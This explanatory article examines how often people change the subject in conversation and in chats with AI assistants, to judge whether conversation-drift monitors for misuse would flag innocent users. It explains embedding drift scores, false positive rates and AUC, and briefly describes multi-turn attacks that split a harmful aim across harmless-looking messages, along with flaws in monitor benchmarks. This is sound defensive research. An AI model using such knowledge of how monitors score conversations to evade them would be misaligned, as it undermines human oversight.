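# Topic changes in conversations between people and AI: what is normal and why it matters

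## What is a topic change, and why would a safety monitor look for one?

A topic change is a point at which a conversation moves from one subject to another. Linguists and sociologists have studied topic changes in human conversation for decades, mostly out of curiosity about how conversations stay coherent. More recently, some designers of safety monitors (software that watches conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT for signs of misuse) have proposed treating a large change of subject as a warning sign. How well that works depends a good deal on how often people with nothing to hide change the subject. The published figures differ widely, partly because the researchers did not all count the same thing.

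An invented chat makes the difficulty visible. Someone baking on a Sunday afternoon sends an assistant six messages:

| | What the user does | Topic change? | New request? | Different dialogue act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the assistant to write out a banana bread recipe | – | – | – |
| 2 | Asks what could replace the eggs | No | No | Yes (instruction, then question) |
| 3 | Asks how many grams a cup of flour weighs | No | Yes | No (question again) |
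| 4 | Tells the assistant to draft a cover letter for a nursing job | Yes | Yes | Yes (instruction) |
| 5 | Points out that the letter names the wrong hospital | No | No | Yes (correction) |
| 6 | Asks how long the bread should bake in a smaller tin | Yes | Yes | Yes (question) |

A *turn* is one message by one party, so this chat has twelve turns, counting the assistant's replies. Some researchers count a message and its reply as a single turn, which halves the number. A *follow-up* is any user message after the first, and this chat has five. Two of the five change the topic, three make a new request and four change the dialogue act. The share of follow-ups that change something can therefore be correctly reported as 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on which kind of change is counted.

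A *new request* is a follow-up that asks for something new instead of continuing or correcting the last task. It may stay on the same topic. In message 3, the user asks a separate question, how much a cup of flour weighs, but is still working on the bread. Another reader might count that question as part of the recipe task, which would lower the middle figure to 40% as well.

A *dialogue act* is what a message does, such as asking, thanking or correcting, whatever its subject. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) labels people's messages to AI in this way, using an older scheme that classifies utterances by the speaker's intention. Such labels carry little information about content. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) points out that a scheme like this can mark a message as a question but doesn't show whether the user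 wants a fact, a summary or a piece of code. A user could also change dialogue act with every message while staying on the same topic, such as banana bread.

### What counts as a topic

The first column of the table is harder to fill in than it looks. *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue* (Soni, Spillane and colleagues, 2021) borrows a definition of topic as a stretch of discourse whose parts share coherent information "about the same thing", which leaves open how broad that thing can be. The topic of messages 1 to 3 could be banana bread, baking or Sunday afternoon. Two annotators marked the topic transitions in the study's collection of telephone calls. On a sample of five calls, they reached a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for this sort of work, though five calls is a small sample, and careful readers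 of the same transcript still put some boundaries in different places.

The sociologist Schegloff, in *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction*, is more sceptical. He holds that analysts have trouble determining the topic of even a single sentence, and that what talk is about and what it does are separate structures. His main example is a phone call from the 1970s in which a teenager, Bonnie, asks her on-and-off boyfriend Jim whether she can borrow his gun (a BB gun). Jim agrees about eighty lines of transcript later, after they have discussed which gun she means, a pantomime for her drama class, the musical *Annie Get Your Gun* and whether Bonnie is a good actress. The topic changes several times before Bonnie's request is answered. It is just as ordinary for several complete exchanges to stay on one topic, as the first three messages of the baking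 chat do.

Anyone who infers intentions from topics alone could misread that call. They would hear the conversation wander and miss that Bonnie was explaining why she had asked for the gun.

Topic changes also differ in how gradual they are. EMCA Wiki, an online encyclopedia of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), distinguishes stepwise from disjunctive movement between topics. In a *stepwise transition*, the subject shifts gradually, and each turn connects to the one before. In an *abrupt topic change*, the disjunctive kind, the new subject is unrelated to what came just before. Both topic changes in the baking chat are abrupt, because the cover letter has nothing to do with baking. If, after message 3, the user had instead asked why American recipes measure in cups, then why the United States never adopted the metric system, then who tried to make it do so, the chat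 would have moved from baking to political history without an abrupt change.

Stepwise transitions are hard to count for that reason. Yang, whose thesis reviews the research on topic in conversation, reports that scholars widely regard them as the most common way to change topic, but that they have been studied much less than abrupt changes because examples are long and hard to spot. A count that includes only clear breaks will miss most of them. Soni and colleagues put every kind of transition under one label, so their counts don't distinguish abrupt changes from gradual ones.

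### Why published counts disagree

Researchers use the terms for topic changes inconsistently. Yang found that two groups of researchers had used "topic shading" for opposite patterns. In research on AI, *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) uses "context switch" to mean a move to a new topic. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses it to mean a move to a related subtopic, which Sinha and colleagues would presumably count as staying on the same topic.

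The number of labels also matters. Sinha and colleagues give their models two options, "pivot" to a new topic or "refine" the current one. Message 3, the flour question, does neither, so whoever labels it has to choose an option that doesn't fit. *ES-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory for dialogue systems, uses four labels that distinguish related new topics, complete shifts, elaborations and direct responses. With those labels, the flour question might count as a related new topic or as an elaboration.

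Whether a message counts as a topic change also depends on what it is compared with. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the follow-ups in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. For each follow-up, the model was given only that message and the user's first request. The paper's "new request" category covers a new topic, a substantial reformulation of the original request, or unrelated input. In one real example, a user asks for a phrase in Viennese dialect and then for a different one, which is a new request by most standards but hardly a new topic.

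In the baking chat, that procedure would count message 5, the complaint about the wrong hospital, as new because it differs from the request for banana bread, even though it only corrects the letter. It would not count message 6, which goes back to the bread. Messages 3 and 4 would probably count as new either way. The total is still three out of five, as in the table, but with message 5 in place of message 6.

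*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserved the label "completely new request" for messages unrelated to what came earlier. It compared each message with the user's previous one and had a separate label for messages that extend or build on the prior task. About 55% of follow-ups count as new under the broad WildChat definition, compared with about 17% under the narrower *ThoughtTrace* one. The users also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. Neither figure should be read as a rate of topic change.

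### Why a monitor would look at the whole conversation

A person can pursue a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless, so a filter that judges messages one at a time can miss it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives this as a reason to score the whole conversation.

To do that with little computation, a monitor needs a number for how far the conversation has moved. That number usually comes from *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so software can learn the numbers from large amounts of ordinary text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, shows a map of embeddings with 200 numbers per word, in which the nearest neighbours of "sweet"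 include "honey", "candy" and "chocolate". It gives the cosine as the standard way to compare two embeddings, whether of words, sentences or documents.

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ with $n$ numbers each, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of both lists, so only their directions affect the result. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

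In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, the recipe request is (4, 3), the flour question is (3, 4) and the cover letter request is (−3, 4). All three have length 5. For the recipe and the flour question, the numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the similarity is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96. For the recipe and the cover letter, the numerator is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling the recipe's numbers to (8, 6) would change neither similarity.

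A *drift score* is one minus the cosine similarity between the current turn and an earlier point in the conversation. The maximum is 2. Measured from the recipe, the score is 0.04 for the flour question and 1 for the cover letter. Monitors differ in the earlier point they choose. Mishra and colleagues measure from the opening of the session, while *HoloAegis* (2026) compares a fast-moving average of the conversation with a slow-moving one. A *similarity heuristic* is a rule that treats a high drift score as evidence of misuse. Such a rule would rank the cover letter as the most suspicious turn in the Sunday baker's conversation, although the baker was only applying for a job.

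### How to judge a detector

Three quantities help describe how well a rule like this performs. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 conversations, and 10 of them are misuse. The *base rate*, the share of all conversations that are misuse, is 1%. Suppose the monitor flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 innocent ones. Its *false positive rate*, the share of innocent conversations it flags, is 10%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are misuse, is 8 out of 107, or about 7%.

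People often confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 10% sounds as if nine in ten flags are right, but in this example more than nine in ten are wrong. This happens because the base rate of guilty conversations is so low that a small share of the innocent ones far outnumbers a large share of the guilty ones.

The fourth quantity is *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of misuse than to a randomly chosen innocent conversation. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but on its own it is nearly useless for working out how many innocent people a detector will flag. Its reliability also depends on the innocent examples in the test. Mishra and colleagues noticed that in CoSafe, an existing set of test conversations, every gradual attack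 had three user messages and every comparison case had one, so a detector that only counted messages would score a perfect 1.0.

The same worry applies to topic changes. If the innocent conversations in a test all stick to one subject, a similarity heuristic will look excellent in the test but may wrongly flag ordinary users who ask about banana bread and then a cover letter. To predict the false positive rate, a designer needs to know what share of innocent conversations contain a shift in topic large enough to trigger the heuristic. None of the three columns in the table gives that share directly. Many new requests barely change the drift score, a change of dialogue act may not change it at all, and a count of topic changes may leave out the gradual ones.

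Most published rates are also per message, whereas the false positive rate is per conversation, and a low rate per message can produce a much higher rate per conversation. If each follow-up had a 10% chance of being an abrupt topic change, independently of the others, about 41% of innocent conversations with five follow-ups would contain at least one.

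## How do people change the subject with each other, and how often?

People often change the subject without noticing. Harvey Sacks, the sociologist who founded conversation analysis, taught that the best way to reach a new topic is to connect it to what was just said, rather than finish the old topic and start another. In one of his examples, talk about food going bad turns into talk about lead poisoning from Mexican pottery.

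Much of the early work on how people change the subject uses the same few collections of recorded phone calls. *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation* (Yang, 2019) reuses three of them, a total of 112 calls, mostly between friends, relatives and neighbours in America and England.

### Gradual and prompted changes

Gail Jefferson, who transcribed those calls, described in 1984 how people move away from talking about somebody's troubles. The person with the trouble sums it up, then moves to a side issue. The listener takes up the side issue until both have settled on it, then makes a remark that fits the side issue but could also start a new topic. The conversation then moves to that topic, which in Jefferson's account is a report of a good time.

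Yang finds the same five steps in calls that aren't about troubles. In one call, Lesley and her mother start by talking about a hailstorm, which the mother sums up as terrible weather for the time of year. Lesley says the flowers aren't coming out, and they go through the daffodils, crocuses and snowdrops. Lesley has also been feeding her roses and has run out of manure, but Mark is coming home tomorrow and can mix some more. Her mother asks when he gets in, and soon they are agreeing about how awful it is to get up in the small hours to travel. Each remark follows closely from the one before, but a drift score measured from the hailstorm would probably be high by then.

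Yang chose the examples and accepted almost any summing-up as the first step, so they show that the pattern can fit other topics, not how often it does. (A hailstorm that batters the crocuses is arguably a trouble anyway.)

Remarks may be connected by the situation rather than by their wording. Olguín (2026), in *Topic*, repeats an exchange from Sacks's lectures in which someone trying to rent an apartment says he has a fourteen-year-old son, hears that this is all right, and adds that he also has a dog. A landlord might object to either one, but a reader who didn't know about the apartment might well think he had changed the subject.

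Sometimes a single word reminds a speaker of something else, and Sacks called this kind of topic change a *touched-off* transition. In one of the calls Yang studied, Jenny mentions a mutual friend, Jano, while explaining why someone stayed at home. Vera says, "Oh I met Jano yesterday", and reports that Jano has received a form about a job. In another, a complaint about unwanted T-shirts reminds Lesley's mother of an Indian skirt that she never wore. Speakers usually announce the reminder with "oh", "you know" or "hey". Yang found that "by the way" was uncommon, though earlier researchers had offered it as a typical announcement. In the example she discusses, it introduces something with no visible connection to what came before.

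Touched-off changes feel sudden, but they don't count as abrupt topic changes because the new subject is linked in content to the old one, even if only by a single name.

### Opening an unconnected topic

Abrupt topic changes tend to happen in predictable places. Button and Casey (1985), in *Topic Nomination and Topic Pursuit*, list three places where a topic often starts without growing out of an earlier one: after the greetings, after the speakers have closed a topic, and once they have begun to say goodbye. Speakers usually introduce a new topic there in a way that leaves the other person free to take it up or let it drop.

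The vaguest way to start a new topic is a *topic initial elicitor*, a question such as "What's new?" that asks for a topic without suggesting one. The editors' summary in *Topic Organization* (1985) describes a three-turn sequence in which one person asks the question, the other offers some news, and the first person takes up that news as the topic, for instance by saying "Really?".

An *itemised news enquiry* asks for news about a named subject. "When are you getting your dining room suite?" asks for the latest on something the speaker half knows about. "How's your foot?" follows up on a known trouble, while "How's everything at the restaurant?" only names a place where something might have happened. Button and Casey argue that these questions invite more than the missing fact. Portia, asked about the restaurant, says that it was really busy last night, like summer, which leaves obvious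 things to ask next. Button and Casey contrast this with a caller who rings a school to find out whether it will open that day, then says thank you and goodbye once she knows. Many questions to an AI assistant, such as how many grams a cup of flour weighs, look more like the call to the school.

With a *news announcement*, the speaker gives a headline about their own affairs and waits for the other person to ask for the rest. Olguín describes a call in Spanish in which a mother is already passing the call to her son when her daughter says that Daddy thinks Macarena, the daughter's baby, has changed completely. The mother says "Oh really?", the daughter just confirms it, and the topic develops only after the mother asks what he said.

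Schegloff later used a wider term, *topic proffer*, for questions that offer the other person a topic of their own to talk about. As Yang explains, he noticed that a willing answer to a topic proffer leads to more talk, and an unwilling one ends it. Most requests work the opposite way. If someone asks to borrow a gun, for example, agreeing can settle the matter, while refusing usually takes more talk.

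A short answer can cause trouble even when it is informative. *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation* (Riou, 2017) describes a man who has been telling his cousin how lonely he is after a break-up. The cousin asks whether he is working twelve hours a day. He says "yeah", and then "yeah" again. The cousin tries a third time, asking "nine to nine?", and the man explains how the shifts work.

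### How speakers mark a change

Listeners assume by default that a remark is related to the one before it. Riou builds on this point, arguing that speakers have to do something to cancel the assumption only when they want to be heard as starting a new topic.

"Anyway" is a familiar way to change the subject. In one of Yang's calls, Joy is admiring how much Lesley's son has grown, then says, "Anyway what I'm phoning for", and turns to some papers in an envelope. Speakers can also use the word to return to an old topic. In an example from Soni and colleagues, two strangers asked to discuss places they like to go discover that they both have family connections to Plano, Texas, then use "anyway" to get back to favourite places. Searching transcripts for the word would find both new topics and returns to old ones, but would miss the many changes that speakers mark in some other way.

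Riou measured how often people signal a change of topic, using 90 minutes of face-to-face conversation between friends or relatives. She looked for three signals: a question, an unusually wide range of pitch, and an opening word or phrase such as "well", "so" or "you know". Of the topic changes whose pitch she could measure, 40% had at least two of these signals, compared with 8% of the stretches that stayed on topic. Another 17% of the changes had none.

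Questions were the strongest single signal of a topic change. They made up 25% of topic changes and 8% of everything else. But nearly four in five questions (191 of 243) didn't change the topic, because topic changes were much less common than staying on topic.

Speakers can change the subject without a marker such as "anyway" when the old topic has plainly run out. In one of Riou's recordings, a woman has been talking about her husband's colleague. Her listener says "hm", there is a sniff and a short pause, and the woman says, "I went and saw their house the other night." Lesley and her mother do the same when they finish discussing some cushion covers. One says "Right", the other says "Yes", and after more than a second the mother asks whether Lesley is teaching that week. Olguín notes that a lull doesn't always lead to a new topic, since speakers sometimes return to the old one after the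 silence.

### Who makes the change

*Conversational Shift Work* (West and Garcia, 1988) examined conversations between men and women who didn't know each other. It found that most topic changes were either made jointly or a way of coping with a topic that had died out. In a minority of cases, one person seemed to change the subject without the other having helped to end it, and men made those changes. West and Garcia connect this to control over what gets talked about. The study covered strangers in the 1980s, so its findings may not apply to couples or colleagues today.

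Okamoto and Smith-Lovin (2001) turned ideas like these into a system for coding group discussions of a task, to model who suggests new topics and whose topics get lost. They were mainly interested in status, because earlier research had suggested that it affects whose topics a group develops.

Soni and colleagues also report that speakers share topic changes unevenly. In 62% of the phone calls they studied, one speaker made at least two more changes than the other. Chance alone would produce a similar result. If a coin toss decided who made each change, the gap would be two or more in about 73% of calls with eight changes and 45% of calls with seven. So the 62% is weak evidence that one person tends to steer the conversation.

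### Schegloff's objection

All of this assumes that there are topics to change. Schegloff doubts that analysts can settle the topic of even one sentence, and he thinks longer stretches are harder. When people change the subject gradually, the subject of the whole stretch can be unclear even if the subject of each sentence is clear. Speakers also name their topics for reasons of their own. In an example he takes from Sacks, someone tells a newcomer, "We were in an automobile discussion", which restarts the discussion and invites the newcomer to join it. An analyst with the whole transcript can also interpret earlier remarks in light of later ones, which the speakers hadn't yet heard.

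Yang thinks Schegloff goes too far in putting actions before topics. Schegloff's case rests on one phone call, the one about the BB gun, and it can't be common for so much talk to separate a request from its answer. Speakers also treat topics as real when they say "anyway" or apologise for wandering off the point. Schegloff himself calls the idea of topic less straightforward than it looks, not hopeless.

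Part of the objection doesn't apply to counting topic changes, because an annotator only has to judge whether a remark is still on topic, not say what the topic is. Schegloff allows that this may be possible. The main problem is gradual changes. The hailstorm call gets from weather to early mornings, but two careful people could put the boundary in different places, such as at the flowers, the manure or Mark, or one could count three changes where the other counts one.

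### How often people change topic

Soni and colleagues annotated topic changes in 215 calls from Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between American strangers. The callers chose a subject from a list of about 70 but were free to talk about other things. An average call had 96 turns and 8 topic changes, or one change every 12 turns. Most calls had between 5 and 13 changes.

Longer calls had more topic changes (a correlation of 0.74), and differences in length account for about 55% of the variation in the number of changes. The researchers found no pattern in how long topics lasted as a call went on. People seem to keep changing the subject for as long as they talk, and a long call that stayed on one topic would have been very unusual.

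How far to trust such a count depends on whether a second annotator would have produced a similar one. Plain percentage agreement is a poor guide, because most turns don't change the topic and two people who marked turns at random would still agree on most of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator marks 10 changes in 120 turns, and 7 of those turns are the same. They disagree on 6 turns, so $p_o$ is 95%, while $p_e$ is about 85%. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.67.

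That is close to the 0.64 on Switchboard, so if both annotators marked about one turn in twelve, they shared roughly two-thirds of their boundaries. The 0.64 is rather uncertain, because at the average rate the five calls used for the check would contain only about 40 topic changes.

The same team also applied its guidelines to ten dialogues from Topical-Chat, a collection of typed conversations in which people discuss facts that researchers supplied. The topic changed every 2.8 turns in these dialogues, more than four times as often as on the phone. The team didn't measure agreement between annotators for these ten.

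For *TIAGE*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021) labelled topic changes in 500 typed conversations from an earlier study, in which people were given short character profiles and asked to get to know each other. The conversations averaged about 15.6 turns and 3.5 topic changes, or one change every 4.5 turns. Two annotators judged each turn, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.48. On a test portion, the first annotator found 61% of the changes the second had marked, and 69% of the first's marks matched the second's.

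Other researchers measured the time between topic changes. Crow, whom Soni and colleagues cite, found in 1983 that couples changed topic every 48 seconds on average. Riou identified 212 changes in the 90 minutes of conversation she studied, or about one every 25 seconds. A second coder checked a third of the material, and agreement between the coders was 0.73 (kappa).

| Conversations | Average spacing of topic changes | Kappa |
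|---|---|---|
| Phone calls between strangers (Soni and colleagues) | 12 turns | 0.64 (five calls) |
| Typed chats about supplied facts (Soni and colleagues) | 2.8 turns | Not measured |
| Typed chats between people playing characters (Xie and colleagues) | 4.5 turns | 0.48 |
| Talk between friends or relatives (Riou) | 25 seconds | 0.73 (a third of the material) |
| Couples (Crow) | 48 seconds | – |

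### Why the counts differ so much

The definition is unlikely to explain the gap between 12 turns and 2.8, since the same researchers used the same guidelines for both. The setting is a better explanation, though the sample is only ten dialogues. People who have a set of facts to get through have a reason to change topics quickly. Xie and colleagues similarly noted that some of their own participants may have rushed from topic to topic to exchange their profile details.

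Turns also differ in size. On the phone, a turn can be a laugh or a single "yeah", and several of these may occur while one person tells a story. Typed messages tend to contain more, so the same amount of conversation takes fewer turns. If that is right, some of the extra topic changes in typed chats come from counting by turns, not from people changing the subject more readily.

Definitions probably matter more for the counts based on time. Riou counts any move to a different aspect of the current subject and any return to an earlier one. Under this rule, the hailstorm, the flowers and the roses could all count separately. Her recordings also average about one change every 12 units. This matches the Switchboard figure only by coincidence, because her unit is the smallest stretch of speech that could stand as a complete turn, and one turn may contain several.

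These counts show that changing the subject is normal, but none of them separates abrupt changes from gradual ones, so they don't give the rate of the abrupt changes that would most easily raise a drift score. Xie and colleagues told their annotators to read two turns on either side of the one they were judging so that they would catch gradual changes too.

### What may not carry over to typed chat with a machine

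These rates vary too widely to predict how often people change the subject with AI assistants. If only the user changed the subject, so that all the changes fell on half of the turns, the Switchboard rate would put a topic change in one user message out of six. The rate in the character chats would put one in nearly half of user messages, and the Topical-Chat rate in about seven out of ten. There are also reasons to expect people to behave differently with a machine.

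Speakers owe it to the other person to signal a change of subject, and that person may ask them to explain it. In one of Riou's conversations, Jim tries to move from biology research to fractals. He opens with "well" and widens his pitch, as he should, but his friend still asks what fractals have to do with biology research, and Jim has to explain. Xie and colleagues found that even in typed chats with strangers, people often comment on the old topic ("that's cool", "that's too bad") before they bring in the new one. The researchers attribute this to politeness.

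Users don't have to signal a change of subject to an assistant, though some will do it from habit. Someone who asks about flour and then tells the assistant to draft a cover letter, without an "anyway" in between, has skipped a courtesy, which isn't evidence of bad intent.

The signals that remain are also weaker. Typing removes pitch, and the text alone doesn't show the silence from which two speakers can tell that a topic has run out. Opening words and questions remain, but opening words were the least informative of Riou's three signals, and questions can't distinguish a new topic if most of what a user types is a question or an instruction.

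Assistants also put up little resistance to a change of subject. A person can ignore a new topic or return to the old one, but an assistant will usually go along with a new request, such as one for a cover letter. West and Garcia found that one-sided topic changes were the exception between strangers, but they may well be the norm between people and assistants.

A finished answer also leaves little to keep the old topic going. Once the user knows what a cup of flour weighs, the conversation is at a point where Button and Casey would expect an unconnected topic. This can happen after every reply, which might make abrupt changes a larger share of topic changes with AI than between friends.

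On the other hand, a user can change the subject by opening a new chat, while few people would end a phone call and ring back to discuss something else. If someone starts a new chat for the cover letter, neither conversation contains a topic change.

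## How often do chatbot users start something new in mid-conversation?

Estimates of how often chatbot users make a new request in mid-conversation range from about one in six follow-up messages to more than one in two. All the estimates come from collections of chats that researchers can read, and they cover only what happens within a conversation. The collections contain chats from different groups of users, and researchers used three different definitions of a new request.

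### Whose chats are in the collections

WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) compares seven collections and dates the conversations in WildChat's main release to between April 2023 and May 2024. A later release runs to July 2025, and its public version has about 3.2 million conversations. People reached the service through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so they were probably more technical than the average person.

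Some of the apparent users were programs. When Jin and colleagues prepared WildChat for training a model in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, they dropped users with more than 100 conversations because programs had often generated those users' prompts. Suh and Chang removed duplicates, stock prompts and texts that appeared in more than one collection. This removed about 40% of the English conversations in WildChat, but only 5% to 7% in two collections of chats that people had chosen to share. A program that pastes one text after another into the same chat could add many new requests without any person deciding to start something new.

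LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations between about 210,000 people and 25 models, from April to August 2023. Its users came to a demonstration page for the Vicuna model or to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models side by side. People testing a chatbot have a reason to ask it unconnected questions, which would raise the count of topic changes. Suh and Chang also found role-play in 9.3% of LMSYS conversations and adult or illicit content in 10.4%, compared with 3.0% and 4.6% in WildChat.

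*ThoughtTrace*, by Jin and colleagues, reports that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS end after one *exchange*, meaning one message and its reply. These conversations contain no follow-ups, so every rate per follow-up describes a minority of conversations. The users who write the most messages influence that rate the most.

Other collections rely on people choosing to share their chats. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users posted to a website of that name. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched an internet archive for links to chats that people had made public, and collected 142,808 chats from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. ShareLM combines conversations from several sources, and volunteers can add their own through a plugin.

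Shared conversations probably change topic less often than others, because someone who wants to show friends a clever answer is more likely to post a chat that sticks to the point than one that moves from banana bread to a job application. Yan and colleagues stress that their users weren't chatting for researchers, who can change people's behaviour by watching. That is an advantage, but it doesn't remove this selection bias. Developers also split ShareGPT's long conversations into pieces to train Vicuna, so any topic change that falls where a conversation was split is lost.

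The product matters too. Shared ChatGPT conversations average 5.3 exchanges, while those from Perplexity, which works more like a search engine, average 1.4. A collection with more Perplexity users would have fewer follow-ups of any kind.

For *ThoughtTrace*, the researchers paid 1,058 people through Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. Each participant thought of two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes to do each with an AI model. They also wrote down why they had sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The researchers acknowledge that people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt "cleaner intentions" than usual. This could make them less likely to change topic.

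This affects how well a count from one collection applies to another. Suh and Chang trained software to tell from a user's messages alone whether a conversation came from WildChat, LMSYS or ShareChat. It was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and 68.8% of the time when given only the first message. In a separate test, they selected conversations from pairs of collections to have the same mix of topics, tasks, kinds of follow-up and lengths, and accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. So adjusting WildChat to match another service's topics wouldn't make its users a good stand-in for that service's users.

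The collections also include misuse, while a false positive rate concerns only innocent conversations. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation software flags about 6% of user messages in WildChat and about 3% in LMSYS and ShareChat. These figures don't measure misuse exactly, since the software may flag a crude joke and miss a polite request for help with fraud. Still, at these levels, the misuse in the collections is unlikely to change the counts much.

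AI companies have far larger and more representative logs. OpenAI publishes figures on what people use ChatGPT for, based on a sample of messages from individual accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. But topic counts don't show whether baking and job applications came up in the same chat. Outsiders also can't check such figures, as Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, complains in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. She co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven collections of chats whose users agreed to share them.

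### Three counts of new requests

The highest figure comes from WildChat. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort its user messages, and found that 40.4% were new requests and 27.07% were first requests. First requests aren't follow-ups, so new requests made up 40.4 / (100 − 27.07), or about 55%, of follow-ups.

The 40.4% is not a share of all WildChat messages. WildChat conversations average 2.54 exchanges, so about 39% of user messages would have been first requests if the researchers had included every conversation, but they reported 27%. Leaving out only the single exchanges would have lowered the figure to about 21%, so they may also have left out the longest conversations, as they did with those of more than ten turns when they prepared their training data.

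Leaving out single exchanges doesn't affect the 55%, because they have no follow-ups. But the overall rate would probably have been lower with more long conversations in the sample. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were second attempts at the original request with some feedback or correction, which leaves at most 17% for new requests.

The scheme has only four labels for follow-ups: new requests, second attempts with feedback, second attempts without feedback, and praise. None of them fits a message that builds on a good answer. In one of the published examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a particular world, then how that world's social classes see the practice. The model labeled this a second attempt with feedback, although the user doesn't seem to be correcting anything. It may have labeled other messages of this kind as new requests. In another example, the user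 says "hi" and then asks for a long poem about AI. The poem counts as a new request, though it is the user's first request.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of follow-ups were *new asks*, meaning that they make sense without anything that came before. They were studying how much of a conversation a model has to reread to answer the latest message. To identify new asks, they gave GPT-5 the conversation so far and told it to look for words that depend on context, such as "it", "the second one" or "no, not that". A message with any such words couldn't be a new ask.

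The researchers used a small, heavily filtered sample of 200 conversations from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, nearly all in English and each five to ten exchanges long. Every conversation had to contain a keyword from a list covering coding, mathematics, science, business, education and creative writing, and the researchers removed any that a toxicity detector flagged. Removing flagged conversations makes the sample more useful for estimating what innocent users do. The length requirement makes it less typical, because most conversations are much shorter.

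The lowest figure comes from *ThoughtTrace*, where 12.5% of user messages were "completely new" requests and 25.2% were first requests. About 17% of follow-up messages therefore started something new (12.5 / (100 − 25.2)). These percentages evidently cover every conversation in the collection. It has 2,155 conversations and 17,058 messages, about half of them from users, so first requests would make up 25.3% of user messages, almost exactly the reported share.

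| Study | Conversations | A follow-up counts if it ... | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat, apparently without single exchanges | starts a new topic or task, or differs a lot from the first request | 55% |
| Huang and colleagues | 350 filtered conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges | makes sense on its own | 36% |
| *ThoughtTrace* | 2,155 conversations by paid participants | moves to a topic unrelated to what came before | 17% |

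### Why the counts differ

The baking chat shows how much the count depends on the definition. The WildChat procedure would probably count three of the chat's five follow-ups as new: the flour question, the cover letter and the complaint about the hospital.

Huang and colleagues would probably count two, the flour question and the request for a cover letter, because both make sense on their own. The messages that mention "the eggs", "the letter" and "the bread" all refer to something earlier. *ThoughtTrace* would also count two, the request for a cover letter and the return to the bread after the complaint about the hospital. It would probably count the flour question as building on the recipe. Only the request for a cover letter is new under all three definitions.

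Real conversations produce odder results. Huang and colleagues print one in which the user asks four questions in a row about *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the last three, the user asks in slightly different words whether the setting affects the model's calculations. Each would count as a new ask because it is a complete question, though the user is arguably asking the same thing three times. In another conversation, a user asks for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film, then an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film, and then types two people's names with no instruction.

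The design of *ThoughtTrace* probably lowered its rate of topic changes. Participants had to pick a task and finish it in ten minutes, which left little time for anything else. They could also press a button to start a new chat, though they rarely seem to have done so, since 1,058 people with two tasks each produced barely more than one conversation per task. The study also separated the two tasks, so moving from the first to the second never counted as a topic change. At home, someone might plan a trip and then ask for a cover letter in the same chat.

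So part of the gap between 55% and 17% could come from the people and the setting. Suh and Chang's work can help separate their effect from the effect of the definition, because they applied labels very like those of *ThoughtTrace* to WildChat. They found a completely new request in 14.2% of WildChat conversations. Their sample must include single exchanges, because the shares for the four kinds of follow-up add up to less than 100%, even though a conversation can have several kinds. If about 60% of the sample were single exchanges, as in WildChat as a whole, roughly 36% of the conversations with follow-ups would contain a completely new request.

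Under the broad definition, the corresponding share should be well over half. If 55% of all follow-ups are new requests but few of the late ones are, then more than 55% of the early ones must be new requests, and every conversation with a follow-up has an early one. The two definitions therefore produce very different results for the same collection. The comparison is rough because Suh and Chang used only English conversations and had removed duplicates, but it suggests that the definition explains a large part of the gap.

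### New requests and abrupt topic changes

All three counts are probably higher than the rate of abrupt topic changes in the same conversations. For the two higher counts, this follows almost directly from the definitions. The request for a second Viennese phrase counted as new in WildChat but didn't change the topic, and neither do three complete questions about temperature.

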